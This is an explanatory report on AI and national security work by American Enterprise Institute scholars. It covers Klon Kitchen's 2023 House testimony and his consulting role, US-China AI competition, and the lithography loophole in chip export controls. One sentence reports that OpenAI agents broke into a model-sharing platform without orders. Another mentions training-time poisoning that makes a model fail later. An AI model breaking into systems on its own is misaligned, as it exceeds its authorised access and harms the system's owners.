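# The American Enterprise Institute's scholars on AI and national security, including Klon Kitchen

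## AEI's AI scholars and Klon Kitchen's career

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a broadly center-right think tank in Washington, D.C., founded in 1938. Its researchers publish on policy, brief officials and testify before Congress. Several of them write about how the armed forces should use artificial intelligence, how the United States should compete with China over it, and how far governments should regulate it. Their interest grew with generative AI, which produces text, images or code and which most people first encountered through ChatGPT in late 2022.

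The best-known statement on military AI by an AEI scholar is Klon Kitchen's testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee on July 18, 2023. Kitchen, a former intelligence officer, had by then worked in the Senate and at two think tanks, and he also held a job at a consulting firm. Readers can better judge his testimony, and other work on AI that carries AEI's name, if they know which positions the institute itself endorses and where else its scholars work.

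### Money and the rule against institutional positions

AEI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts and the institute may not back candidates. It takes no money from any government, American or foreign, according to its donation page, *Support AEI*. Individuals, foundations and corporations fund its work. The same page lists a $25,000 gift for joining AEI's National Council, whose members get access to private gatherings.

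AEI's revenue and budget are large for a think tank. Impala's *American Enterprise Institute for Public Policy Research*, an automated summary of tax filings, gives revenue of $75.4 million and an operating budget of $72.8 million for filing year 2025. Ballotpedia's *American Enterprise Institute* cites tax data showing revenue of $38.8 million in 2011, so revenue has nearly doubled since then, before adjusting for inflation. Impala lists the Sarah Scaife Foundation and the Kern Family Foundation among the major supporters, and puts the largest grant of 2024 at a little over $4.2 million. US law does not require a charity of this kind to publish its donors, and AEI's donation page names no companies. These sources therefore do not show whether chipmakers or cloud providers help fund the institute, which publishes papers on chips and cloud computing.

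AEI says that it takes no institutional positions. This notice appears on the cover of Kitchen's (2023) written testimony, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline*, with a statement that the views are the author's own. In denying a claim that AEI had held a staff meeting on whether it was still conservative, its spokesperson, Keller (2023), said that scholars may disagree with management and with one another.

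AEI says that, as a tax-exempt body, it is "generally prohibited" from trying to influence legislation. The restriction does not apply to its individual scholars, and AEI says they "frequently do take positions", including for or against particular bills. DeSmog, a website critical of the institute, quotes this account in its profile *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)*.

AEI as an institution has no view of AI. A headline such as "AEI backs tighter chip controls" would attribute one scholar's argument to the whole institution, when another scholar there might reject it. An accurate attribution names the scholar and gives AEI as the affiliation.

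The rule does not make the institute neutral, though. The American Enterprise Institute's mission statement, *About AEI*, roots its scholars' work in a belief in democracy, free enterprise and "American strength and global leadership", among other commitments. People who share those starting points will probably reach a narrower range of conclusions than randomly chosen experts would. When several AEI scholars agree that heavy regulation of AI is a bad idea, that is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with different politics. Their disagreements are more informative, because a shared outlook cannot explain them.

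### The technology center and the scholars

Much of AEI's work on AI comes from its Center for Technology, Science, and Energy (CTSE), which also covers public health and climate change. The center's director is M. Anthony Mills, a senior fellow. According to AEI, he studies the federal government's role in science and the relationship between scientific expertise and democratic government.

In its self-description, the American Enterprise Institute's *About Us*, CTSE places itself in a "center-right tradition" and promises policies that address serious concerns about government oversight and new technologies "without falling into populism and doomerism". Doomerism is a dismissive word for the expectation that a technology, nowadays usually AI, will end in catastrophe. The center defines neither term, but in the surrounding text it criticizes illiberal forces on the left and the right and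 institutions tempted by technocracy (rule by experts). Populism therefore seems to mean the angry reaction against experts and large institutions. The center wants to avoid that reaction, though it also distrusts rule by experts.

The center grants that some concerns about AI are serious. But it lists the conclusion that advanced AI could kill a great many people as something to avoid falling into, before anyone has argued about the evidence. Individual scholars differ in whether they then argue about it.

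Besides Kitchen, six AEI scholars write about AI or about the contest with China that surrounds it. Four of them approach it mainly through economics and regulation:

- James Pethokoukis, a senior fellow and former financial journalist, writes on economic growth and innovation, and makes the case for technological optimism in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*
- Will Rinehart is a senior fellow who works on the political economy of technology. An author page at PYMNTS, a payments-industry news site, lists AI regulation and the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, among Rinehart's subjects.
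- Bronwyn Howell, a nonresident senior fellow based in New Zealand, studies the economics of regulation, first in telecommunications and more recently in AI.
- Shane Tews, also a nonresident senior fellow, covers cybersecurity, internet governance and data policy, and runs a consulting firm, Logan Circle Strategies.

The other two have backgrounds in foreign policy. Hal Brands, a senior fellow and a professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, is a historian of American strategy who writes on rivalry between great powers. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow, works on China and technology. He previously advised the State Department on relations with Beijing.

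These posts are current as of 2025, except for Rinehart's, which comes from an undated page. Think-tank appointments turn over quickly, so any of them may have changed by late 2026.

A nonresident senior fellow is affiliated with a think tank and publishes under its name, but usually has a main job elsewhere, which the title doesn't identify. Kitchen has been a nonresident senior fellow since at least early 2023.

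### From counterterrorism to technology policy

Kitchen spent more than 15 years as an intelligence officer. *Klon Kitchen*, a biography from George Mason University's National Security Institute, lists his posts: lead analyst on al Qaeda's senior leadership at the Defense Intelligence Agency, a program assessment job under the Director of National Intelligence, and work on cyber strategy at the National Counterterrorism Center. He also held that center's chair at National Defense University, the Pentagon's graduate school, where he had earned a master's degree in strategy and security studies. His first degree was in biblical studies. None of this is technical training, which is relevant when he turns from strategy to what AI models can do.

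He then became national security adviser to Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican. The biographies do not date the job, but Sasse took office in January 2015 and Kitchen had left by 2018. Kitchen was also staff director of a Senate Banking subcommittee on national security and international trade and finance. The full committee oversees export controls, which forbid or require a license for the sale of listed goods to certain countries and later became the main American tool for slowing Chinese AI. In the same period he worked on creating the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to draft a national strategy for conflict in cyberspace.

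In 2018 Kitchen joined the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as senior research fellow for technology. On May 11, 2020, the Heritage Foundation (2020) announced a new Center for Technology Policy with Kitchen as its first director. He was already writing regularly about China. The Heritage Foundation's staff page *Klon Kitchen*, which now marks him as a former employee, lists an April 2019 report urging Washington to treat China as a security threat to 5G mobile networks. He described Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, as an extension of the Chinese government.

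Heritage said in the 2020 announcement that its new center would "formulate and promote conservative public policies" and that the foundation does not support policies that deviate from its principles. A Heritage paper therefore carries some institutional weight, while an AEI paper carries only its author's, which affects how to read Kitchen's work at each think tank.

Kitchen moved to AEI sometime after that announcement. An older author page at The National Interest, *Klon Kitchen*, lists him as a resident fellow there, which suggests that AEI was at first his main employer. By February 2023 he was nonresident.

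### Beacon Global Strategies

Kitchen's new main job was at Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm founded in 2013. On February 2, 2023, Beacon Global Strategies (2023) announced that he had joined as managing director to lead its Global Technology Policy Practice. The announcement also mentioned his AEI fellowship. His position at Beacon had been public for more than five months when he testified in July.

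Beacon sells advice to companies whose business depends on government decisions. The firm describes its fields as global public policy, government procurement and geopolitical risk. In practice, it tells clients what officials in Washington or abroad are likely to do, whom to talk to, and how to sell to government. According to the 2023 announcement, another executive, Barry King, advises clients with national security technology on "go-to-market strategy", dealing with stakeholders, and budgets. Many of the staff used to work at the agencies they advise clients about. King had been deputy chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, and Jon Darby, who joined alongside Kitchen, had been director of operations at the National Security Agency.

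Kitchen himself helps "technology leaders anticipate and manage geopolitical risks", according to Beacon Global Strategies' undated staff page, *Klon Kitchen*. Neither that page nor the announcement names his clients. The firm has since moved further into the area that AEI's China scholars write about. In January 2026 it opened an export control practice led by another managing director, Meghan Harris, and advised by a former senior official of the Commerce Department bureau that administers those controls, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Beacon Global Strategies Launches New Export Control Practice* (2026).

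Kitchen most likely still holds posts at both Beacon Global Strategies and AEI in late 2026, but the latest dated evidence for either is more than two years old. A press release of June 6, 2024, in Beacon's *News & Insights* (2024) quotes him as managing director. The latest dated evidence for AEI is an article of July 6, 2024, on AI and cloud computing, which appears in a list of his writings kept by George Mason University, where he has also been a senior fellow. Beacon's undated staff page gives both the Beacon and AEI posts as current.

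### The 2023 hearing and the question of disclosure

The published record of the hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), lists Kitchen as "Nonresident Senior Fellow, American Enterprise Institute". The chairman, Mike Gallagher, also introduced him by his AEI post, and the cover of his written testimony gives only "Senior Fellow". Beacon appears in none of these. The other two witnesses, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, and Haniyeh Mahmoudian of DataRobot, were identified by their companies. Wang described Scale AI's military products in his opening statement, and Mahmoudian told members that she was testifying in an individual capacity.

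None of this amounts to concealment, since Beacon had put out a press release and biographies such as The Dispatch's *Klon Kitchen* and Aspen Digital's *Klon Kitchen* list both jobs. People with two affiliations often testify under the one that fits the occasion. But a member of Congress or a reader who had only the witness list would have taken Kitchen for a think-tank scholar and not known that he also advised technology companies.

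The rules of the U.S. House of Representatives require nongovernmental witnesses to file a *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, on which they state whether they represent themselves or an organization. They also state whether they are a fiduciary (someone, such as a director or officer, with a legal duty to act in an organization's interest) of any body with a stake in the subject of the hearing. The answers can reveal a second affiliation. Eight days after Kitchen testified, the former intelligence officer David Grusch (2023), in a *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* for a hearing on unidentified anomalous phenomena, listed both an old government title and a current post as chief operating officer of a foundation.

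Searches turned up no copy of Kitchen's form, which may be among the scanned appendix pages that the online text of the hearing omits, so it is unknown whether the form mentions Beacon. It is also unclear whether it had to, because a managing director of an advisory firm may not be a fiduciary, and the firm may not have a stake in a hearing on battlefield AI. Committees police the rule themselves. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, examined forms from three House committees, including Armed Services, for *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* and concluded that the rule did not capture every potential foreign conflict of interest among think-tank witnesses.

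Beacon's clients could have gained or lost from what Kitchen recommended. Tighter limits on technology sales to China reduce some American companies' revenue and protect others from competition. Advisers do not have to name their clients on the form, so even a complete one would not show whether any company Beacon advised stood to gain or lose.

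## Klon Kitchen's 2023 testimony on military AI

Kitchen called AI a "lifeline" for the United States. In his written statement, he says the country was spending too little on its armed forces and that, a year earlier, he had not been confident it would stay ahead of China in AI. He argues that generative AI could secure that lead and produce the growth to pay for a stronger military. He also warns of hostile use of the same tools, machines that people trust too much or cannot understand, and European rules that make it harder for allies to work together.

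### The comparison with China

Kitchen breaks an advantage in AI down into algorithms, data and hardware. In mid-2022 he would have said the United States led in algorithms and China in data, because the Chinese government has free access to what its people and companies record. He called hardware a "jump ball", meaning that either side could win it. American firms design the most advanced chips but rely on factories deep within China's sphere of influence, chiefly in Taiwan, to make them.

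By July 2023 he thought all three might be shifting in America's favor. American researchers had led the work on large language models, the text-predicting programs behind ChatGPT, and the country still attracted the best people. Export controls were keeping the most advanced graphics processors out of China. He pointed out that developers train many of the new models on the open internet, which makes the Chinese government's own data less valuable. He also hoped that censorship and repression would bias that data and hold back Chinese AI.

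Generative AI explains only part of this rescoring, because export controls would have hurt China's position even without ChatGPT. Chinese developers can also use text from the open internet, so it reduces China's advantage without giving the United States one. The remaining reason is the hope about censorship. When Representative Ro Khanna asked about data at the hearing, Kitchen conceded that an American recovery there was "in one sense aspirational", according to the transcript published by the House Armed Services Committee. It depended partly on synthetic data (training examples generated by a model), and he suspected the technique was not ready. For battlefield uses, he agreed with Alexandr Wang of Scale AI that well-prepared military data would matter most.

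Wang went further on censorship, expecting Beijing to "squash a lot of the technology" because nobody could reliably censor a language model. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, also doubted that Chinese models would approach ChatGPT's level. But in January 2025, the little-known company DeepSeek released R1, a model similar to ChatGPT. That April, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told another House subcommittee at a hearing on DeepSeek that China had caught up (Thierer, 2025). In 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

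Censorship did not hold Chinese models back in the way Kitchen hoped, probably in part because much of it acts on conversations. ChinaFile describes an early Chinese chatbot that told users to change the subject or restarted the chat window. Such controls limit what a model will discuss, but they need not make it worse at mathematics, programming or planning a supply route.

His view of hardware has held up better. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that the United States and like-minded countries still led in advanced chips, and that the United States still led in total computing power.

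Kitchen's argument about algorithms relies heavily on talent. When Representative Bill Keating asked whether Congress should lower immigration barriers for AI researchers, Kitchen replied that immigration policy was outside his expertise, though he called access to global talent essential for national security. He told another member that, according to research from Georgetown University, most foreign research students, including Chinese students, stay in the West. He worried more about China buying Americans' data or collecting it through TikTok.

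### From world output to the defense budget

Kitchen's economic argument relies on a June 2023 study by the consulting firm McKinsey. The study estimated that generative AI could add the equivalent of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and about twice that if companies also built it into the software they already use. Kitchen also cites its estimate that existing technology could automate activities that take up 60 to 70 percent of employees' time. He concludes that this prosperity should be "the backbone of a renewed American military".

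He does not estimate how much of the money would reach the military. By a rough calculation, it would be a small part. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it would receive $650 billion to $1.1 trillion of McKinsey's total if the gains were spread in proportion to output. Federal revenue is roughly 17 percent of national output, so the government would collect $110 billion to $190 billion of that. If defense received its usual share of federal spending, about an eighth, it would gain about $14 billion to $23 billion a year. The defense budget was above $800 billion in 2023, so this would be an increase of less than 3 percent.

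The real figure could be much higher if American companies, which lead the industry, captured more than a quarter of the gains, or if Congress gave defense more than an eighth of the new revenue. But Kitchen doesn't argue for either possibility. Pensions, health care and interest on the debt would compete for the same money. Automation could also shrink the tax base, because most federal revenue comes from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. Kitchen himself points out that the defense industry is struggling to meet demand from the war in Ukraine, and money alone would not fix that, because adding factories and skilled workers takes years.

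The productivity gains at the start of Kitchen's chain have also been slow to appear. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, published in November 2026, his AEI colleague Pethokoukis (2026) discussed a Federal Reserve paper which found that AI had so far contributed little or nothing to the recent faster growth in US productivity. Pethokoukis was not surprised and expects the gains to come. His expectation is a reason to treat Kitchen's chain as unproven rather than refuted, but a defense planner in 2026 could not have based a budget on those gains.

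### Disinformation, cyberattacks and the longer term

Kitchen names two near-term dangers, cyberattacks and disinformation. Attackers could use generative AI to find and exploit weak points in software faster, strike many targets at once, and adapt when defenders respond. It would also help them write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or access. At the hearing he also predicted that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, would surge when the war in Ukraine slowed, and that generative AI would make the surge worse. He thought the war had held these attacks down because the Russian government had redirected many of the criminal groups to wartime targets.

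All of these attackers are people, working for hostile states or criminal groups. Kitchen did not consider attacks that AI systems might start without orders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

Kitchen expected disinformation made with cheap synthetic text, images and video to weaken trust in elections and public institutions. He was right that almost anyone could already make such material. But a fake changes politics only if it reaches people, persuades them of something they did not already believe, and alters what they do. His statement cites no campaign that had managed this, so it supports the prediction that disinformation would increase much more strongly than the prediction that it would work. Counting the fakes in circulation would not show whether they work either, since most could go unseen or unbelieved.

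Kitchen then sets out four longer-term challenges:

- **Volume of knowledge.** AI will produce findings faster than people can check and interpret them.
- **Opacity.** A system may give the right answer without anyone being able to explain how it got there.
- **Authority.** People tend to defer to a system that usually performs well, including in situations unlike those in its training data.
- **Lethal autonomy.** Some weapons may find and attack targets without direct human control.

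These problems make one another worse. An officer who cannot see how a system chose a target has little basis for overruling it, and has less time to try when many such recommendations arrive at once. Kitchen says that autonomous weapons must respect the laws of war, including distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain). He asks for "clear guidelines" and international cooperation, but does not say whether a human should approve each strike, which is what a commander would most need the guidelines to settle. Haniyeh Mahmoudian of DataRobot was more definite at the hearing, saying that in lethal cases "we do not want the AI to make the decision."

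At the hearing, Khanna raised the subject of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI as broadly capable as a person. He did so because Elon Musk had told him and the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, that it was five or six years away. Kitchen called a five-year timeline "aspirational". He expected models to become more agile and more broadly useful, and to show abilities that nobody had trained them for. Mahmoudian also thought five years was too soon. Wang called the concept ill-defined and said that current systems had trouble with "basic math".

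The forecast runs until July 2028, five years after the hearing, so it could still prove correct, but that looks less likely than it did at the time. By late 2026 AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it no longer had the weakness Wang pointed to. Kitchen's more modest prediction, that general-purpose models would become increasingly capable, has come true faster than his tone in 2023 suggested.

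### Regulatory interoperability

Kitchen's most distinctive claim is that allies need regulatory interoperability, meaning technology rules compatible enough for companies and armed forces to cooperate. He argues that armed forces will depend on commercial products because private companies build most generative AI and sell it across borders. If two allies regulate those products very differently, a company may not be able to offer the same one in both countries, and the allies' forces could end up with tools that do not work together. He told Gallagher that military interoperability would be "predicated on" regulatory interoperability.

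In his written statement, Kitchen described the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, as overly prescriptive and especially costly for small companies, and he objected to plans to keep European data inside the EU. He cited an open letter in which more than 150 European companies warned that the law could drive innovative firms and investors abroad. At the hearing, he said the EU seemed to have decided that it must constrain American technology to build its own.

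The step from civilian rules to joint military operations is the weak part of this argument. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it could harm joint operations only indirectly, through commercial products. For example, a European army that plans its logistics with an American company's model would have a problem if the company withdrew the model from Europe. But Kitchen gives no example of a civilian technology rule blocking a joint mission or shared system, and allied forces have worked together for decades under different national laws.

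His criticism of the EU grew sharper after the hearing. In an August 2023 op-ed for the Washington Examiner, Kitchen accepted that AI needs "thoughtful, considered regulation" and praised the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from leading AI companies. He wanted allies to copy those commitments and accused the EU of regulating first and asking questions later. To show the economic harm, he wrote that the EU economy had grown about 6 percent over two decades and the American economy 82 percent. This cannot be right for real growth, because the EU's output rose by much more than that. The figures resemble a comparison in current dollars, which counts the euro's fall against the dollar as lost output.

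By January 2024 he was describing the Act as protectionism. In an article for The Cipher Brief, republished by his main employer, Beacon Global Strategies, he called it "little more than a tool" for exploiting American technology in the name of digital sovereignty. He also blamed the Biden administration for sending mixed signals. The US trade representative, Katherine Tai, had publicly expressed concern about a few dominant American companies, while the deputy national security adviser, Anne Neuberger, had described technology as central to American power. Kitchen wanted Washington to "aggressively counter" foreign limits on US technology firms.

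Kitchen's own evidence makes the charge of protectionism harder to sustain, because it shows that many of the European companies the Act would supposedly help opposed it. Kitchen answers that the EU is harming the firms it means to protect. It is at least as likely that many European lawmakers were mainly trying to prevent harm from AI and accepted the cost to business.

Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, explains Europe's position differently, putting more weight on low investment, divided markets and dependence on infrastructure from outside the EU. Csernatoni wants Europe to spend more and to regulate AI with both civilian and military uses.

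Since then the regulatory gap has narrowed. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, the EU is scaling back the AI Act and Washington is also retreating from regulation, but the two are competing for AI investment instead of cooperating on AI's risks. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from a Brussels think tank that studies regulation, reports unprecedented European concern about whether the United States is still a credible guarantor of Europe's security. Kitchen may still be right that compatible rules help allied forces, but such rules do little for a government that doubts its ally would defend it.

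### The case for adopting AI quickly

In his written statement, Kitchen discussed why AI matters and what might go wrong with it, but wrote little about how fast the armed forces should adopt it. He argued his position on that mainly in answers to questions.

After Representative Pat Ryan asked how the Pentagon could get better control of its data, Kitchen added some general advice, which was to treat the difficulties of AI as "challenges that have to be managed, not solved." He said the government would miss its opportunity if it waited for a perfect solution. Safeguards mattered, he said, but the military should not have to perfect them before it begins.

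When Representative Elissa Slotkin asked the witnesses what kept them up at night, Kitchen named "a simply more effective and efficient enemy" rather than any exotic weapon. He expected AI to change supply chains, logistics and office work first. Slotkin had watched Russia's supply failures in Ukraine and understood the point immediately. If that is the nearest danger, the United States has reason to hurry, because an American force that delays out of caution will face opponents who move fuel and ammunition better than it does.

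The answer to Slotkin also makes the advice to Ryan easier to accept. An error in a parts forecast usually does less harm and is easier to reverse than an error in choosing a target, so the military could start with logistics while it worked on the harder cases. Kitchen never made this distinction. Without it, "managed, not solved" applies equally to a warehouse program and an autonomous weapon, and doesn't help decide how much testing each needs.

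Wang made more proposals that Congress could act on. He said military equipment generated 22 terabytes of data a day, and most of it was wasted because people overwrote the hard drives or left them in closets. He wanted one central repository, with the data labeled so that developers could train models on it. He also wanted every purchase of an AI system to include testing and evaluation against the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Both proposals suited his company, which prepares data for the government and was building a platform for evaluating models.

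The 22 terabytes Wang cited could fit on a single large hard disk in 2023, and he gave no source for his claim that China's military generates far less. He also said that China was outspending the United States on military AI by about three to one. As a share of the military budget, he put the ratio closer to ten to one, with China spending 1 to 2 percent and the United States 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The two ratios are consistent if the American defense budget is roughly three times the Chinese one.

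Mahmoudian also wanted faster adoption, and argued that governance, meaning rules and procedures covering an AI system from data collection to monitoring in use, would help. Representative Matt Gaetz suggested that human oversight would make AI harder to deploy widely. She replied that an organization which sets its standards once can apply them to each new system, so later approvals go faster. Mahmoudian (2023) adds in her written testimony that slow purchasing is itself a risk, because data change over time and a tool may be out of date before anyone uses it.

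Kitchen and Mahmoudian both want the military to use AI soon and with safeguards, so they disagree less than their emphasis suggests. They differ on whether safeguards mostly take time or save it, which probably depends on how much work carries over from one system to the next. Record-keeping, staff training and data standards should carry over well. Tests for a maintenance tool, however, reveal little about a targeting tool, which fails in different ways and does more damage when it does. Neither witness gave an example from the armed forces with measured results, and Mahmoudian said that the military was not her field.

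The Pentagon has since moved toward Kitchen's position. Its January 2026 AI strategy makes rapid adoption a central aim, though the strategy does not show how many units use AI or whether they supply their troops any better for it. The Pentagon has also shown an early sign of taking Wang's approach. Seven months after Wang urged Congress to make testing a standard part of buying AI, his company, Scale AI, was set to evaluate large language models for the Pentagon, according to a February 2024 news report that the National Security Institute at George Mason University lists among articles that mention Kitchen.

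### Companies as the front line

In 2024 Kitchen wrote more about what AI runs on, including electricity and cloud computing, and about the ambitions of the United Arab Emirates. After DeepSeek's success he warned that Beijing was trying to get "every ounce of performance" from the chips it had, according to a post on AEI's technology site. He had been less wary of Chinese AI when he testified to Congress, where he hoped that China's political system would slow its development.

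In an undated essay in *AI and National Security*, published by the technology services company Kyndryl, Kitchen tells executives that the private sector is "the front line". He discusses dangers that his testimony left out, such as hidden weaknesses in foreign-made hardware and attackers who corrupt a model during training so that it goes wrong much later. He recommends that companies check where their components come from, build security into AI projects from the start, and consider using the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Mahmoudian had recommended the same framework to Congress in 2023.

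In the essay, Kitchen also urges companies to hire "firms specializing in geopolitical intelligence". Beacon sells such advice, but the byline identifies him only as a senior fellow at AEI.

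## The AI contest with China and controls on chipmaking

In his 2023 testimony, Kitchen scored the United States and China on algorithms, data and hardware. Hal Brands, a historian of American strategy at AEI, wrote in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (2025) that the AI race matters because the country that leads in an era's key technologies "tends to set that era's rules". He thought President Trump was putting the American lead at risk by weakening the policies that might hold China back.

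### Hal Brands on technology and power

Brands set out most of his premises in an AEI podcast with his colleague James Pethokoukis in autumn 2025. He argues that technological leadership brings power over international rules, as it did for Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. He counts AI among the technologies that matter, though he grants that the value of many of them is still unproven. In his view, rules written in Beijing would be worse for democracy and human rights and would permit more seizures of territory. He also thinks the United States can protect its lead, partly by refusing to sell China advanced chips.

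The historical premise is the hardest to establish. Britain and the United States also had powerful navies and rich economies, so two cases cannot show how much of their influence came from technology. Brands adds that a leading country must also turn its inventions into broad economic gains. This is sensible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because he could attribute any inventive country's loss of power to a failure to spread its inventions. His policy advice requires only the weaker premise that falling far behind a rival in a major technology is dangerous.

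Brands distinguishes building the most capable models from putting AI to use across a country's economy and armed forces. He thought the United States was doing well at building models but was less sure about how well it was using them. His 2025 Bloomberg column, which a South Korean newspaper republished as *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, gives several reasons for worry. China is bringing robots into its factories on a large scale, and its government can direct private companies more easily than Washington can. Chinese companies also do well with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Chip controls affect the use of AI as well as its development, because running a model for millions of people takes a lot of computing power. But they can't make American factories or army units adopt AI faster.

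Brands extends the argument in *Geopolitics of AI*, an eighteen-chapter collection he edited, which Books-A-Million (2026) lists as a July 2026 publication. According to a review by Alnajar of Kennesaw State University, he calls American advantage "the bedrock of stability" in an age of artificial general intelligence. Another contributor, Mark Leonard, expects AI to become a commodity, which would erase any first mover's advantage. Alnajar points out that Brands himself describes first movers as "eventually overtaken" but applies this to America's rivals. If American leads erode too, they can support stability only for a while, and Brands would need to explain what happens afterward.

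By September 2026 Brands was arguing that the United States could slow AI development without falling behind. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes this conditional on "reciprocal Chinese restraint". In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) gives one reason to think the country could slow down without losing its lead. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which he considers more important than a lead of a few months in research.

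On that view, chip controls help make a slowdown safe, but they may also make a deal harder to get. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to reject any agreement that would leave it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. Controls designed to keep China second give it a reason to refuse, so Brands would have to explain which controls he would give up in a negotiation.

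Few other AEI foreign and defense scholars seem to have written about AI at length. AEI's *The Chip War's Next Battleground* (2026), a short commentary from the Financial Times, describes AI supply chains as the next field of conflict between the United States and China. Michael Rosen, who writes for AEI's technology center, covers the contest more as a commentator. His *Our AI Race with China* (2026) approvingly quotes congressional testimony that compared selling China advanced chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the space race. Ryan Fedasiuk has done the most detailed work.

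### How older machines print advanced chips

In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue that China is getting around controls on the newest chipmaking machines by using older ones it bought legally. Both kinds use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost $150 million to $400 million each. The Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. ASML also supplies about 90 percent of the most capable older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and which China could still buy.

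EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 nanometers for DUV light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. An immersion DUV machine sharpens its image by shining the light through a layer of purified water above the wafer. It still cannot print the finest lines of an advanced chip in a single exposure, because lines that close would blur together.

Chipmakers solve this with multi-patterning. In the simplest version, they print every second line, process the wafer, and then put it back in the machine to print the missing lines in the gaps. Two exposures can roughly halve the spacing between lines, and further exposures can reduce it again. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine, and it is developing a 5 nm process. (These names refer to generations of manufacturing, and no longer to the size of any particular part.)

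Each additional exposure takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones. Small errors ruin chips and reduce the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC's 5 nm process costs an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, and that SMIC's yields are as low as 20 percent. The notes in AEI's PDF of the report cite only a March 2025 trade-press article for these figures.

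If the extra 40 to 50 percent is per wafer, the percentage difference in cost per working chip is much larger. With a yield of 20 percent at SMIC and, say, 80 percent at TSMC, a working SMIC chip would cost nearly six times as much as a TSMC one. Huawei, SMIC's main customer, can bear such costs partly because export controls have cut it off from TSMC.

### How many wafers the machines could print

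ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, including 129 immersion machines. Fedasiuk and Torres multiply the 129 by China's 70 percent share of sales and get about 90. They don't say whether the 70 percent is a share of machines sold or of revenue. If it is a share of revenue, 90 is probably too low, because most of the machines sold to China belonged to an older series that costs less than ASML's newest immersion models.

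A machine that prints 275 wafers an hour, every hour of the year, makes about 2.4 million passes, and ninety of them make about 217 million. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and on DUV machines the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. Annual output depends on how many of those steps the immersion machines have to do.

| Work done on the immersion machines | Passes per wafer | Wafers a year, running nonstop |
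|---|---|---|
| All 80 steps, with 12 layers exposed twice | 92 | 2.4 million |
| All 80 steps, with 12 layers exposed four times | 116 | 1.9 million |
| Only the 12 critical layers, exposed two to four times | 24 to 48 | 4.5 million to 9 million |

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 machines could sustain "several million" wafers, presumably per year. The estimate holds only if other machines print most of the simpler layers. That assumption is reasonable, since factories normally use cheaper machines for coarse patterns, but Fedasiuk and Torres should have stated it. Repairs, setup and test wafers also keep any factory from running nonstop. But some of these machines can print 330 wafers an hour, which would raise every figure in the table by a fifth.

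Even the lowest estimate is far more than Huawei needs. The company wants 1.6 million logic dies (single chips cut from a wafer) in 2026. A standard wafer holds roughly 60 dies of the largest size that lithography machines can print. If only 20 percent of them work, Huawei needs about 133,000 wafers, or 7 percent of the lowest estimate.

This supports the authors' claim that China's machines can almost certainly meet Huawei's target, but it raises a question about their choice to target lithography. If the machines bought in one year could meet the target many times over, why does China have only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry? Part of the reason is probably that many of the machines make chips for phones, cars and other products. China is also likely to be short of something other than these machines.

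Fedasiuk and Torres also identify memory and packaging (the assembly of chips into a finished accelerator) as bottlenecks, but consider logic chip production the most consequential. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in the title of an article they cite, calls high-bandwidth memory the bottleneck. If that is still true, stopping the sale of lithography machines would have little effect on Huawei's output in the next year or two, but would matter more once China had solved its memory problem.

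### The three proposals and their costs

Fedasiuk and Torres first want Congress to have the Commerce Department control chipmaking machines by their capability. Current rules depend heavily on the generation of chips a machine is meant for and on what the buyer says it will do with it. Fedasiuk and Torres would instead set limits on measurable properties such as lens aperture, wavelength and how accurately the machine aligns successive layers. They would later extend the controls to vital components, because China might respond by buying parts separately.

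They also want a presumption of denial for all of China. The United States now relies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names, so a Chinese company that is not on the list may still be able to buy a machine. Under a presumption of denial, officials would refuse a sale to any Chinese buyer unless they had a reason to approve it.

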